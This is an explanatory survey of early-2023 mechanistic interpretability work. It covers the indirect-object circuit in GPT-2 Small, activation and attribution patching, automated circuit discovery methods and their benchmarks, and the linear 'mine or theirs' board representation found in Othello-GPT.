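# Mechanistic interpretability in early 2023: attribution patching, Othello-GPT, REMIX and Stephen Casper's critique

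## How researchers looked for circuits at the end of 2022

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a neural network's weights and internal activations to work out how it computes its outputs. Training adjusts millions or billions of weights until the outputs are right, so the procedure the network follows is implicit in those weights rather than written by a person. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared recovering this procedure to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

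For some years researchers mostly recovered fragments of a model's computation, such as a property that one layer encodes. According to Bau Lab's course page *Circuit Discovery*, this began to change in 2022, when a few groups traced the whole path from input to output for particular tasks. Their methods, and the resources those methods required, shaped what people tried in the first three months of 2023.

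### Inside a transformer

GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a transformer, like nearly all language models since. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

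At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which in GPT-2 Small is 768 numbers long. It starts as the sum of a learned vector for the token and another for its position. The stream only carries information between layers, each of which reads from it and adds something back. After the last layer, a matrix converts it into logits.

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. An attention head moves information from earlier positions to later ones. It computes a query $q_j$, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ from the residual stream at each position $j$. Multiplying the query at position $i$ with the keys at $i$ and all earlier positions gives attention weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. The head then adds $\sum_j A_{ij} W_O v_j$ to the residual stream at $i$, where $W_O$ is a learned output matrix. The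 queries and keys determine which positions the information comes from, and the values determine what information is moved. An earlier component can therefore influence a head separately through its queries, keys or values.

An MLP layer consists of neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, applies a nonlinear function and writes the result back. The layer processes each position separately. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) concludes from this that the residual stream is the only channel through which components pass information across layers and positions, which makes it a good place to intervene.

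It seems to be rare for a neuron in a language model to stand for one recognisable thing. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features of the input. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) used small artificial networks to show how this can arise. If features are rare enough, a network can store more of them than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions, though they interfere with each other somewhat. The paper calls this superposition. The 2021 framework had left MLP layers out of most of its analysis, partly because the researchers had had much less success in understanding them, and most of the circuit work that followed was also about attention heads.

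### The indirect object circuit

A circuit is a subset of a model's components, and the connections between them, that carries out a particular behaviour. The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley. It explained how GPT-2 Small performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, and not "John", the subject, which has already appeared twice.

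The model is good at this, but how good depends on the measure. On 100,000 such sentences, which Wang and colleagues built from 15 templates, it scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time. The mean logit difference, the correct name's logit minus the wrong name's, was 3.56. Both measures compare only the two names. Across the whole vocabulary, the model gave the correct name an average probability of 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses IOI in GPT-2 Small as its test case, reports 79.7% accuracy.

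Wang and colleagues explain the model's behavior as a short algorithm that finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. The model carries it out roughly as follows.

- Duplicate Token Heads act at the second "John". They attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that marks the repetition and its location. Induction Heads, which normally help a model to continue repeated sequences, supply the same signal with the help of Previous Token Heads.
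- S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject), in layers 7 and 8, carry this signal to the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction.
- There the signal alters the queries of three Name Mover Heads in layers 9 and 10, so that they attend to "Mary" rather than "John" and copy what they attend to into the output.

The circuit also contains Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the score of the name they attend to, perhaps making confident mistakes less likely. Eight Backup Name Mover Heads normally contribute little but take over if the regular Name Mover Heads are disabled. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes and uses about 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position.

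### Activation patching, step by step

The main tool for finding such things was activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, credit it to a 2020 paper by Vig and colleagues and give two other names for it, causal tracing and interchange intervention. It needs two prompts that differ in one detail which changes the correct answer. Neel Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, a 2023 write-up of a project from his time at Anthropic, takes the sentence above as the clean prompt. The corrupted prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to", for which the answer is "John". The patching metric is Mary's logit minus John's, positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one. The procedure is then:

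1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save all its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, but at one chosen place (say, the residual stream entering layer 5 at the tenth token) overwrite the activation with the saved clean one, and let the rest of the run continue from there.
3. Measure the logit difference. If it has moved towards its clean value, the inserted activation carried information about which name is the answer.
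4. Repeat for every other layer and position.

In Nanda's sweep, the only position that mattered in the early layers was the second subject, the token where the two prompts differ. During layers 7 and 8, the effect moved directly to the final token. Both endpoints are trivial, since the second subject is the only difference in the input and the model's prediction comes from the last position. The informative findings are that the move was sharp and that it happened in the layers that contain the S-Inhibition Heads.

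The map shows where the information is, but not what the model does with it. Nanda gives another explanation that fits the map equally well, in which heads in layers 7 and 8 could carry the name "John" itself to the final token, and later heads could copy every earlier name except that one. Researchers needed more targeted experiments to show that GPT-2 Small first detects the repetition and then moves the result.

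The prompts are nearly identical because a model runs many circuits at once on any sentence, including some that detect that the text is English or that a name should come next. These circuits behave the same way on both prompts, so patching doesn't affect them, and the logit difference cancels most of their effect. It doesn't cancel a fixed bias in the model towards "John", which is a more common word than "Mary". In Nanda's example this bias is about 1 logit, a third of the total difference. Running the experiment again with the clean and corrupted prompts swapped, then averaging the two results, corrects for it.

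### Sufficient or necessary

Patching also works in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. If a corrupted activation destroys the right answer in a clean run, the clean activation it replaced was *necessary* for that answer, whereas a clean activation that restores the right answer in a corrupted run was *sufficient* for it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use two tiny circuits to show how much the results of the two directions can differ.

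Suppose the output is right only if components A and B are both intact. Restoring only one of them in a corrupted run changes nothing, because the other is still corrupted, so an experimenter who patches only in this direction misses both. Corrupting either one in a clean run breaks the behaviour, so patching in that direction finds them. If instead either component is enough, restoring one repairs the corrupted run, but corrupting one in a clean run changes nothing because the other is still intact.

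The IOI circuit contains something close to the OR case. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads compensated. Anyone who tested only for necessity could have concluded that the heads that write the answer hardly matter.

Tests of sufficiency can also mislead. A late-layer component may restore the answer only because the experimenter saved its activation from a run in which everything before it was clean, so its success is weak evidence of where the model computed the answer. In the John and Mary pair, the metric runs from a negative value to the matching positive one, so a patch that just breaks the output, leaving no preference between the names, scores as a 50% recovery.

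### Results hold for the prompts chosen

A patching result concerns the difference between two prompts, or two sets of prompts, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that it doesn't support claims about behaviour outside them. The example pair changes both which name is the indirect object and where that name stands in the first clause (fourth word or second). Using "Mary and John … Mary" as the corrupted prompt would change the name but keep its position. Wang and colleagues tested the two separately. When they patched the outputs of the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads with altered position information, the logit difference fell by at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-Inhibition Heads. When they changed the names but kept the positions, the figure was under 8%. These heads therefore pass on a pointer to the first "John" and hardly any information about the name itself.

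If the circuit works by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, and the model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. The explanation predicted this failure, which is decent evidence that it captures something real. But on the altered prompts the S-Inhibition Heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis does not cover. Nanda has a similar complaint about the IOI work, that the same heads could be doing something quite different on other text.

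### Ablation, path patching and causal scrubbing

Ablation means removing a component's contribution. The crudest way is to set its output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value that later layers may never otherwise receive, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it. They instead replaced each output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. An average over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the fact that some name occurs twice, and detecting that repetition is part of what the circuit does.

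The 26 heads kept 87% of the full model's logit difference when every head outside the circuit was ablated in this way. A harsher test removed some heads from both the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still agreed. They agreed when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for the worst sets found disagreements of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference of 3.56. The model evidently has other ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out. The analysis also didn't cover the MLP layers, although ablating all of them after the first leaves the model unable to do the task.

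Ordinary patching is also limited because a changed activation affects everything downstream. Path patching changes only the connection from one component to another, which separates a direct influence from one that passes through a third component. Wang and colleagues used it to trace the circuit backwards from the logits. They first patched the direct path from each head to the logits and found the Name Mover Heads. Then they patched the path from each earlier head to the Name Movers' queries and found four S-Inhibition Heads. After that, they patched the paths into the S-Inhibition Heads' values.

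Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, also from 2022, starts with a finished explanation and tests it. It treats the explanation as a claim about which activations one could swap without damaging the model's behaviour. For example, if a head's output matters to IOI only through the position of the first subject, replacing it with the head's output on any other prompt with the first subject in that position should preserve the behaviour. If a component is irrelevant under the explanation, activations from a random prompt should also work there. The algorithm makes as many of these swaps as the explanation allows, all at once, working back from the output to the input, and measures how much of the behaviour remains. A large drop means that the explanation is wrong or incomplete. If the behaviour remains, that is weaker evidence for the explanation, and Redwood Research concedes that some incorrect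 explanations would pass.

### The cost at the start of 2023

Every patch requires its own forward pass (a complete run of the model). The John and Mary prompt has 14 tokens, so a sweep of the residual stream in GPT-2 Small takes only 168 runs. Patching each head at each position takes 2,016. Patching each neuron at each position takes about 516,000, even for a single pair of prompts in a very small model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) note in *AtP* that the compute required grows in proportion to the number of components and can be prohibitive for the largest models.

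Researchers' time was probably the tighter limit. For each class of heads in the IOI circuit, someone had to study the attention patterns, guess the heads' role and design an experiment to test the guess. Wang and colleagues list checks that they skipped for lack of time. Evaluating the resulting explanation was also manual. Redwood Research wrote that this required a deep understanding of both the explanation and the behaviour, and saw that requirement as an obstacle to working with larger models and larger teams. Careful manual work also did not guarantee a minimal circuit. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) found that two published circuits could lose 20% of their connections with little effect on how well they approximated the model.

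The models were also small. The 2021 framework dealt with transformers of at most two layers, while GPT-3 had 96. Redwood Research demonstrated causal scrubbing on a small model that checks whether parentheses balance and on a two-layer language model without MLP layers. GPT-2 Small was ambitious by comparison, and researchers taking a first look at GPT-2 Medium, the next size up, already found heads that affect the answer without attending to either name.

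Redwood Research scheduled REMIX, a program that put many people to work on circuits in parallel, mainly for December 2022 and January 2023. In February, Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, began a series of posts arguing that the field was studying toy problems with methods that would not scale. Nanda published attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching, in the same quarter. At the end of March, he published evidence that a model trained on Othello moves represents the board linearly.

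## Attribution patching and the automated search for circuits

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every place a researcher wants to test. Attribution patching estimates all those results from three passes. Nanda worked on it at Anthropic in February and March 2022, with Chris Olah, Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage and Tristan Hume. He left before finishing the project and wrote it up in his own time. His post is dated 4 February 2023, but Kramár and colleagues cite it as 2022, perhaps because he did the work that year.

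### Estimating a patch from a gradient

Suppose $a$ is one activation, such as the output of an attention head at one token, and $m$ is the patching metric. Activation patching measures how much $m$ changes when $a$ takes its clean value in the corrupted run. If the change in $a$ is small, a straight line should approximate the result:

$$m(a_{\text{clean}}) - m(a_{\text{corr}}) \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a = a_{\text{corr}}}$$

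Since $a$ is a list of numbers, the right-hand side multiplies the change in each number by the slope of the metric with respect to that number, then adds up the products. The slopes come from backpropagation, which training uses to compute gradients with respect to the weights. Attribution patching keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradients with respect to the activations, which backpropagation produces for every layer in a single backward pass. The method therefore takes one forward pass on the clean prompt, one forward pass on the corrupted prompt, one backward pass from the metric on the corrupted run, and some subtraction, multiplication and addition.

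Nanda estimates the saving in compute for GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers of 25 heads. Patching each of its 1,200 heads at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four forward passes, which makes it roughly 30,000 times faster. He admits that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because nobody has to patch that naively. A researcher could first patch each head at all positions together, in 1,200 runs, and then patch separate positions only for the heads that matter. Attribution patching would still be about 300 times faster than those 1,200 runs.

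The estimates are linear, so they can also be added together. An attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score is the sum of its scores at each position. Scores from different layers can't be added this way, because part of one component's effect passes through another.

### When a straight line is a bad approximation

The sigmoid curve, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, shows when a slope-based estimate is accurate and when it fails. The curve is steep around zero and nearly flat far to either side. If a patch moves $x$ from −0.5 to 0.5, the slope at −0.5 is 0.235, so the estimated change is 0.235, close to the true change of 0.245. If the patch instead moves $x$ from −6 to 6, the slope at −6 is only about 0.0025, so the estimated change is 0.03, while the true change is 0.995.

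This matters because an attention weight is a sigmoid function of any one attention score when the other scores stay fixed. If a head almost ignores a token on the corrupted prompt and attends fully to it on the clean one, the patch has a large effect, but attribution patching scores it near zero. Attribution patching can also overestimate an effect. When the sigmoid's input goes from 0 to 6, the estimate is 1.5 and the true change is 0.4975. Nanda worries much less about overestimates, since anyone can catch them by actually patching the component, whereas researchers will probably never check a component that scores near zero.

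On the IOI prompts in GPT-2 Small, he compared the estimates with real patching at several levels of detail. They agreed poorly for the residual stream. They agreed well for the outputs of heads, for their queries, keys, values and attention patterns, and for the outputs of whole layers, except the first MLP layer. He thinks GPT-2 Small uses that layer largely as an extension of the token embedding. There are only about 50,000 possible tokens, so the points on the line between two tokens' representations may not be meaningful.

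In the real patch, the changes in the Backup Name Mover Heads' behaviour largely cancel out. The linear estimate doesn't reproduce this cancellation, so it marks the heads as important. Nanda considers this arguably an advantage when looking for the circuit.

Much of the trouble with the residual stream comes from layer normalisation, which rescales the stream to a fixed length before each component reads it. Suppose the stream has only two numbers and a patch replaces (1, 0) with (0, 1). Both vectors have length 1, so normalisation should leave them unchanged. But stretching or shrinking (1, 0) along its own direction has no effect after normalisation, so the gradient in that direction is zero. The linear estimate therefore keeps the old 1 and adds the new one, as if the patch had produced (1, 1). The error is slight when patching a single head's output, which is usually a small part of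 the stream and points in a different direction from the rest. It is severe when the patch replaces the whole stream, even in the last layers, where Nanda had expected the method to be almost perfect. Kramár and colleagues think that treating the rescaling factor as a constant when computing gradients would probably help for the residual stream, but they didn't test it.

Interactions between features are another problem for attribution patching. A Name Mover Head depends on information in its query about which name is repeated, and on information in its keys about where each name is. A simple model of this is $m = xy$, where $x$ and $y$ both go from 0 to 1. The true change is 1, but the estimate is zero because both slopes are zero at the starting point. Activation patching would also fail if it changed only $x$ or only $y$. It succeeds if the patched activation is large enough to contain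 both, which is another reason for attribution patching's poor results on the residual stream. Well-chosen prompts avoid much of this problem. In the John and Mary pair, the names in the first clause are the same in both prompts, so the keys are already right and only the query has to change.

Nanda therefore recommends attribution patching for generating hypotheses, not for confirming them. A researcher can check the highest-scoring components with activation patching, then test the resulting explanation with a stricter method such as causal scrubbing. That seems about right, since attribution patching avoids so many runs that adding a few hundred for checks makes little difference.

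### Scoring the connections

A list of important heads doesn't show which head influences which. Path patching does, but the number of connections grows with the square of the number of components. The linear estimate extends to connections with little extra work, because the input to any component is the sum of what all earlier components wrote to the residual stream. The score for the connection from an early component to a later one is the difference between the early component's clean and corrupted outputs, multiplied by the gradient of the metric with respect to the later component's *input*. One matrix multiplication computes this score for many pairs, using only values from the same three passes. The estimate should also be more accurate for a connection than for a whole layer, because patching one connection is a smaller change.

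On IOI, the result was sparse and partly matched the known circuit. One S-Inhibition Head depended strongly, through its values, on two Induction Heads and a Duplicate Token Head. It also affected the Name Mover Heads through their queries. However, the result was messy, and Nanda said he had explored it less than he would have liked.

### ACDC

His post also mentions a project already under way to automate the search for circuits. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) published it in April as ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Much of the work took place during REMIX, according to Bau Lab's *Automatic Circuit Discovery*. Conmy and colleagues describe circuit research as three steps: choose a behaviour with prompts and a metric, choose how finely to divide the model into parts, and patch repeatedly to remove whatever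 isn't needed. ACDC automates the third step, but people still have to work out what the remaining parts do.

The algorithm treats the model as a graph, with heads and MLP layers as nodes and the connections between them as edges. It then works backwards from the output:

1. Start with the full graph as the current circuit.
2. At each node, take an incoming edge and replace what it carries with the value from a corrupted prompt.
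3. Compare the circuit's output probabilities with the full model's, using the KL divergence, a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold $\tau$, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. Continue until every edge has had its turn.

A higher $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit. On the greater-than task, where GPT-2 Small has to complete a range of years with a plausible end date, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. On IOI, one run took eight minutes on one GPU and returned nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. Runs that kept over a tenth of the edges sometimes took hours.

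The IOI results also show ACDC's weaknesses. When it used the logit difference, ACDC never found the Negative Name Mover Heads, because removing a head that lowers the logit difference counts as an improvement. With the KL divergence, it found them only at a very low threshold, which also let in some heads missing from the manual analysis and produced a circuit of 443 edges.

Conmy and colleagues also treated the edges of published circuits as the right answers and scored how well each method separated them from other edges, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. ACDC scored 0.87 on IOI and 0.85 on greater-than when it used KL divergence, but 0.59 and 0.46 when it used each task's own metric. A reasonable-looking choice of metric therefore brought the method close to guessing on these two tasks. One rival method, which was the same as attribution patching of whole components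 apart from a sign, scored 0.79 on IOI and 0.69 on greater-than.

### Edge attribution patching

Six months later, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the linear estimate to edges instead of components. The method, edge attribution patching (EAP), takes absolute values, averages over prompts and keeps the edges with the highest scores. The paper compared it with ACDC on IOI, greater-than and, in a small four-layer model, completing Python documentation. EAP matched the manual circuits best on two of the three tasks, and ACDC matched them best on the third. ACDC needs a forward pass for every edge it tests, while EAP needs three passes regardless of the number of edges.

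It is surprising that the approximation beat the method it approximates, because its estimates were poor. On the Python task they accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects ($R^2 = 0.27$), and on the fitted line they were about twice too large. Some of the worst errors involved edges from the token and position embeddings. The test may partly explain the result, because it measures agreement with circuits that people found by hand, which Syed and colleagues acknowledge are imperfect. It also depends only on how a method ranks the edges, so a method can get the sizes of the effects badly wrong and still do well.

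EAP cannot use the KL divergence that ACDC relies on, because the divergence from the full model is zero before any patch. Zero is its minimum, so every gradient is also zero. Running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges gave better results on the Python task than EAP alone, and Syed and colleagues recommend that order.

### Fixing the missed components

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Nanda, checked attribution patching's estimates against activation patching itself, which avoided the problem of imperfect manual circuits. They were interested in much larger models, such as the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, which has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a prompt of 1,024 tokens. They studied two reasons attribution patching misses components and fixed both in a variant called AtP*.

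Saturated attention is one cause. For a patched query or key, AtP* recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the linear estimate only for the rest of the model. In the sigmoid example, this replaces the estimate of 0.03 with the true 0.995 before applying the gradient. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation between a neuron's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a neuron raises the metric by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.1. If the linear estimate overstates the indirect part by 10%, making it 0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true effect. AtP* therefore repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. When the blocked layer carries the indirect effect, the two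 parts no longer cancel. Two of the worst misses this corrected were neurons with direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects.

In tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than every alternative, including patching in blocks and patching random subsets. AtP* found more of the components that plain attribution patching had missed. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on two unrelated passages of text than on carefully matched prompts. It also worked for individual neurons, which Nanda had been unsure about in 2023. The fix for cancellation helps less when a researcher averages over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to be specific to one pair of prompts. For neurons in that setting, Kramár and colleagues recommend plain attribution patching.

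Another repair, EAP-IG, is described in *Beyond Patching* (2026). Instead of using the gradient at one point, it averages the gradients at several points along a straight line between the corrupted and clean input embeddings. A related version interpolates the activations. For the sigmoid, averaging the slope at five evenly spaced points between −6 and 6 and multiplying by 12 gives 1.00, close to the true change of 0.995. *RelP* (2025) instead approximates activation patching by building on layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing an output back to its causes.

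### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

By 2025 there were many such methods, and most papers had evaluated theirs in their own way. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides a common test with four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and ARC, which consists of school science questions. It uses language models ranging from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B, as well as a small model trained to contain a known IOI circuit.

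The benchmark measures a circuit's faithfulness as

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{model}) - m(\text{empty})}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and "empty" means that every component is ablated. A circuit that matches the full model's logit difference scores 1. Since any method can do well by keeping nearly everything, the benchmark computes $f$ for circuits that contain between 0.1% and 100% of the edges, and takes the area between the resulting curve and 1. Some of the results are below; lower is better.

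| Method | IOI, GPT-2 Small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | ARC Challenge, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | too slow |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.69 |

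EAP-IG with interpolated inputs did best on average, but plain EAP did better on the hardest task. Scoring whole components worked badly, probably because including a component also includes all its outgoing edges, even those the task doesn't need. Exact patching was slightly better than the other methods on GPT-2 Small but much worse on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples because it was so slow, which may partly explain these results. They also point out that exact patching measures the effect of removing each edge alone, whereas building a circuit means removing thousands of edges together. These methods are therefore limited by more than the accuracy of the approximation, which AtP* improved.

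The benchmark was still in use in 2026, when *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) listed it among the environments that make faithfulness easier to test. But there is now good reason to doubt that faithfulness scores identify the better circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size and found cases where the less accurate one scored higher, sometimes higher than a reference circuit with a known mechanism, even though it reproduced much less of the model's behaviour on new prompts. The search has also become more general. *MechRL* (2026), which still used GPT-2 Small, trained a single policy by reinforcement learning to prune edges for twelve behaviours, and the policy also worked on a behaviour it was not trained on.

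### The same idea with learned features

All of these methods score parts built into the architecture, such as heads, neurons and layers, and many of those parts are polysemantic. In his 2023 post, Nanda suggested applying the estimate to directions that a future solution to superposition might find. He also noted that freezing a model's attention patterns, so that each head keeps attending where it did before, makes the heads purely linear, and the estimate should then work well.

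Attribution graphs, which Anthropic researchers introduced in March 2025, combine similar ideas. The method replaces the MLP layers with transcoders, separate networks trained to reproduce the MLP outputs using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It then freezes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values for one prompt. This makes the input to each feature an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and error terms for what the transcoders fail to reproduce. Backward passes give the size of each contribution, and pruning the small ones leaves a graph that a person can read. The open-source library circuit-tracer, released that May, builds these graphs for open-weight models.

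Unlike attribution patching, this method needs no corrupted prompt, and its arithmetic is exact within the frozen model. The approximation comes from replacing parts of the original model with transcoders. A graph can be wrong about the original model if the error terms are large or the transcoders compute the right output in a different way, so researchers still check it by changing features in the original model and observing the effect. Because attention is frozen, the graph also doesn't explain why a head attended where it did, which is most of what needs explaining in the IOI circuit.

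## The linear board representation in Othello-GPT

Attribution graphs, like many other tools in the field, treat a model's features as directions in activation space. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models generally store features this way. If it holds, researchers can read a feature with a weighted sum of the activations and change it by moving the activations along its direction. Tracing a feature back to the components that produced it would also be easier, because any weighted sum of the residual stream splits exactly into one contribution per component. At the start of 2023, a prominent experiment on a small transformer seemed to contradict the hypothesis.

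### A model trained on Othello moves

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A single move can therefore change squares far from the new disc, and a disc can change colour many times in a game.

In *Emergent world representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its only input was the list of squares played so far, with one token for each of the 60 playable squares, and it was never given the rules or the board. On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only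 0.02% when they removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

To find out whether Othello-GPT computes the board, Li et al. trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the residual stream. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong, compared with 47% for always guessing "empty". Non-linear probes with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer.

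A low error rate shows that the activations contain enough information to work out the board, but the probe may be computing part of the board itself. The list of moves determines the board, so a powerful enough probe could extract the moves and compute the board from them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still raises this concern about the non-linear probes. Li and colleagues partly answered it by showing that the same probes got at least 25.4% of squares wrong on an untrained network, so the probes couldn't do the whole computation alone. They could still have been finishing a computation that the model had mostly done.

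A probe also can't show that the model uses the information, so Li and colleagues edited the activations. They picked a square and used gradient descent to adjust the activations at the latest move until the probe gave that square a different colour. They repeated this at every layer from the fourth to the eighth, because later layers otherwise pick up information from before the edit. They then compared the model's top $N$ moves with the $N$ legal moves on the edited board, counting wrong inclusions and omissions as errors. The model averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 edits, against 2.68 with no edit. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06, against 2.59 with no edit.

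Li and colleagues concluded that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way". This was reasonable, since linear probes had failed and edits made with the non-linear probe had worked. But the model could instead have stored some simpler features linearly, from which the non-linear probe computed the colours. According to Nanda, Chris Olah had predicted this in a discussion with Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, who thought the representation was genuinely non-linear.

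### Mine and theirs

Nanda settled the question at the end of March 2023, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. He had started with activation patching and noticed neurons that fired on every other move. Neuron 1393 in layer 5 seemed to detect a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd moves, when black usually plays, and the opposite colours on even moves. In both cases the opponent has a disc on D1 and the player to move has one on E2. The neuron's input weights added a third condition, that C0 is empty (Nanda numbers the columns from zero). Together these make C0 a legal move along one diagonal.

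The model therefore seemed to store whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. Suppose one coordinate $m$ is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and another, $p$, is 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. There are four cases for an occupied square:

| Player to move | Colour of disc | $m$ | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 1 | 1 |
| White | Black | −1 | −1 |
| Black | White | −1 | 1 |
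| White | White | 1 | −1 |

A linear probe for colour computes $wm + vp + b$, which must be positive for black discs and negative for white discs. The two black rows require $w + v + b > 0$ and $-w - v + b > 0$. Adding these gives $b > 0$. The two white rows require $-w + v + b < 0$ and $w - v + b < 0$, which add up to $b < 0$. No choice of weights satisfies all four, even though the model stores both $m$ and $p$ linearly. The colour is the product $mp$, which a probe with a hidden layer can compute. Nanda guessed that the original non-linear probes had learned to compute this product.

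Nanda trained one set of linear probes only on odd moves and another only on even moves. Both sets were nearly perfect, and their directions were almost exact negatives of each other.

He then edited the board by changing one coordinate. Let $d$ be the direction for one square, scaled to length 1, and $x$ the residual stream after layer 4, the fifth of the eight layers. The edit is

$$x' = x - (1+s)(x \cdot d)\,d$$

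which multiplies the coordinate along $d$ by $-s$ and leaves everything else in $x$ as it was. With $s = 1$ it simply reverses the sign. This worked on the first attempt, and the model switched to moves that were legal on the edited board.

Nanda considered these edits the weakest part of the project. He got his main results in about 20 hours and tested the edits on a handful of case studies rather than a benchmark. Some edits needed a different $s$, and one worked better after layer 3. The model also tended to give newly legal moves less probability than moves that had been legal all along. When training the probes, he left out the first and last few moves of each game, which made the task somewhat easier than the original one.

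### Larger tests and smaller models

Nanda studied this systematically with Andrew Lee and with Wattenberg, who had expected the opposite result. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports that linear probes classifying squares as black, white or empty reached 75.0% accuracy at best, while non-linear probes reached 98.7%. Linear probes classifying squares as "mine", "yours" or empty reached 99.6%. To change the model's representation of a square, they added a multiple of the relevant direction at each layer. Over 1,000 test cases, this left an average of 0.10 errors per case, compared with 0.12 for the gradient-based method and 2.72 with no edit.

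*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) later checked how much of these scores could be achieved without working out any flips. A baseline that records who placed each disc and ignores later flips gets 80% of squares right. Garg's linear probe for colour got only 74%, so its score is no evidence that the model computes the board. The linear probe for "mine or theirs" got 99%, against 81% for the same baseline on that task. A baseline that approximated flips would score higher, but it is unlikely to account for 99%.

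The linear description also helped explain how the model builds the board. Nanda and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer copy the list of played squares to later positions, writing it in a direction nearly opposite to the one for "empty". After those heads, a probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's. The model also represents each disc flipped by the latest move as a linear direction, and subtracting that direction changes the model's predictions in the expected way.

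In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained models with one to eight layers. Even a model with one layer and one head played legal moves about 95% of the time, and linear probes could read much of the board from one-layer models. Editing the represented board hardly affected the one-layer models' moves, but it did affect those of a four-layer model with one head per layer. In the eight-layer model, edits in the last two layers had no effect even though probes were close to their most accurate there, so a probe can evidently find a clear representation at layers where the model no longer uses it.

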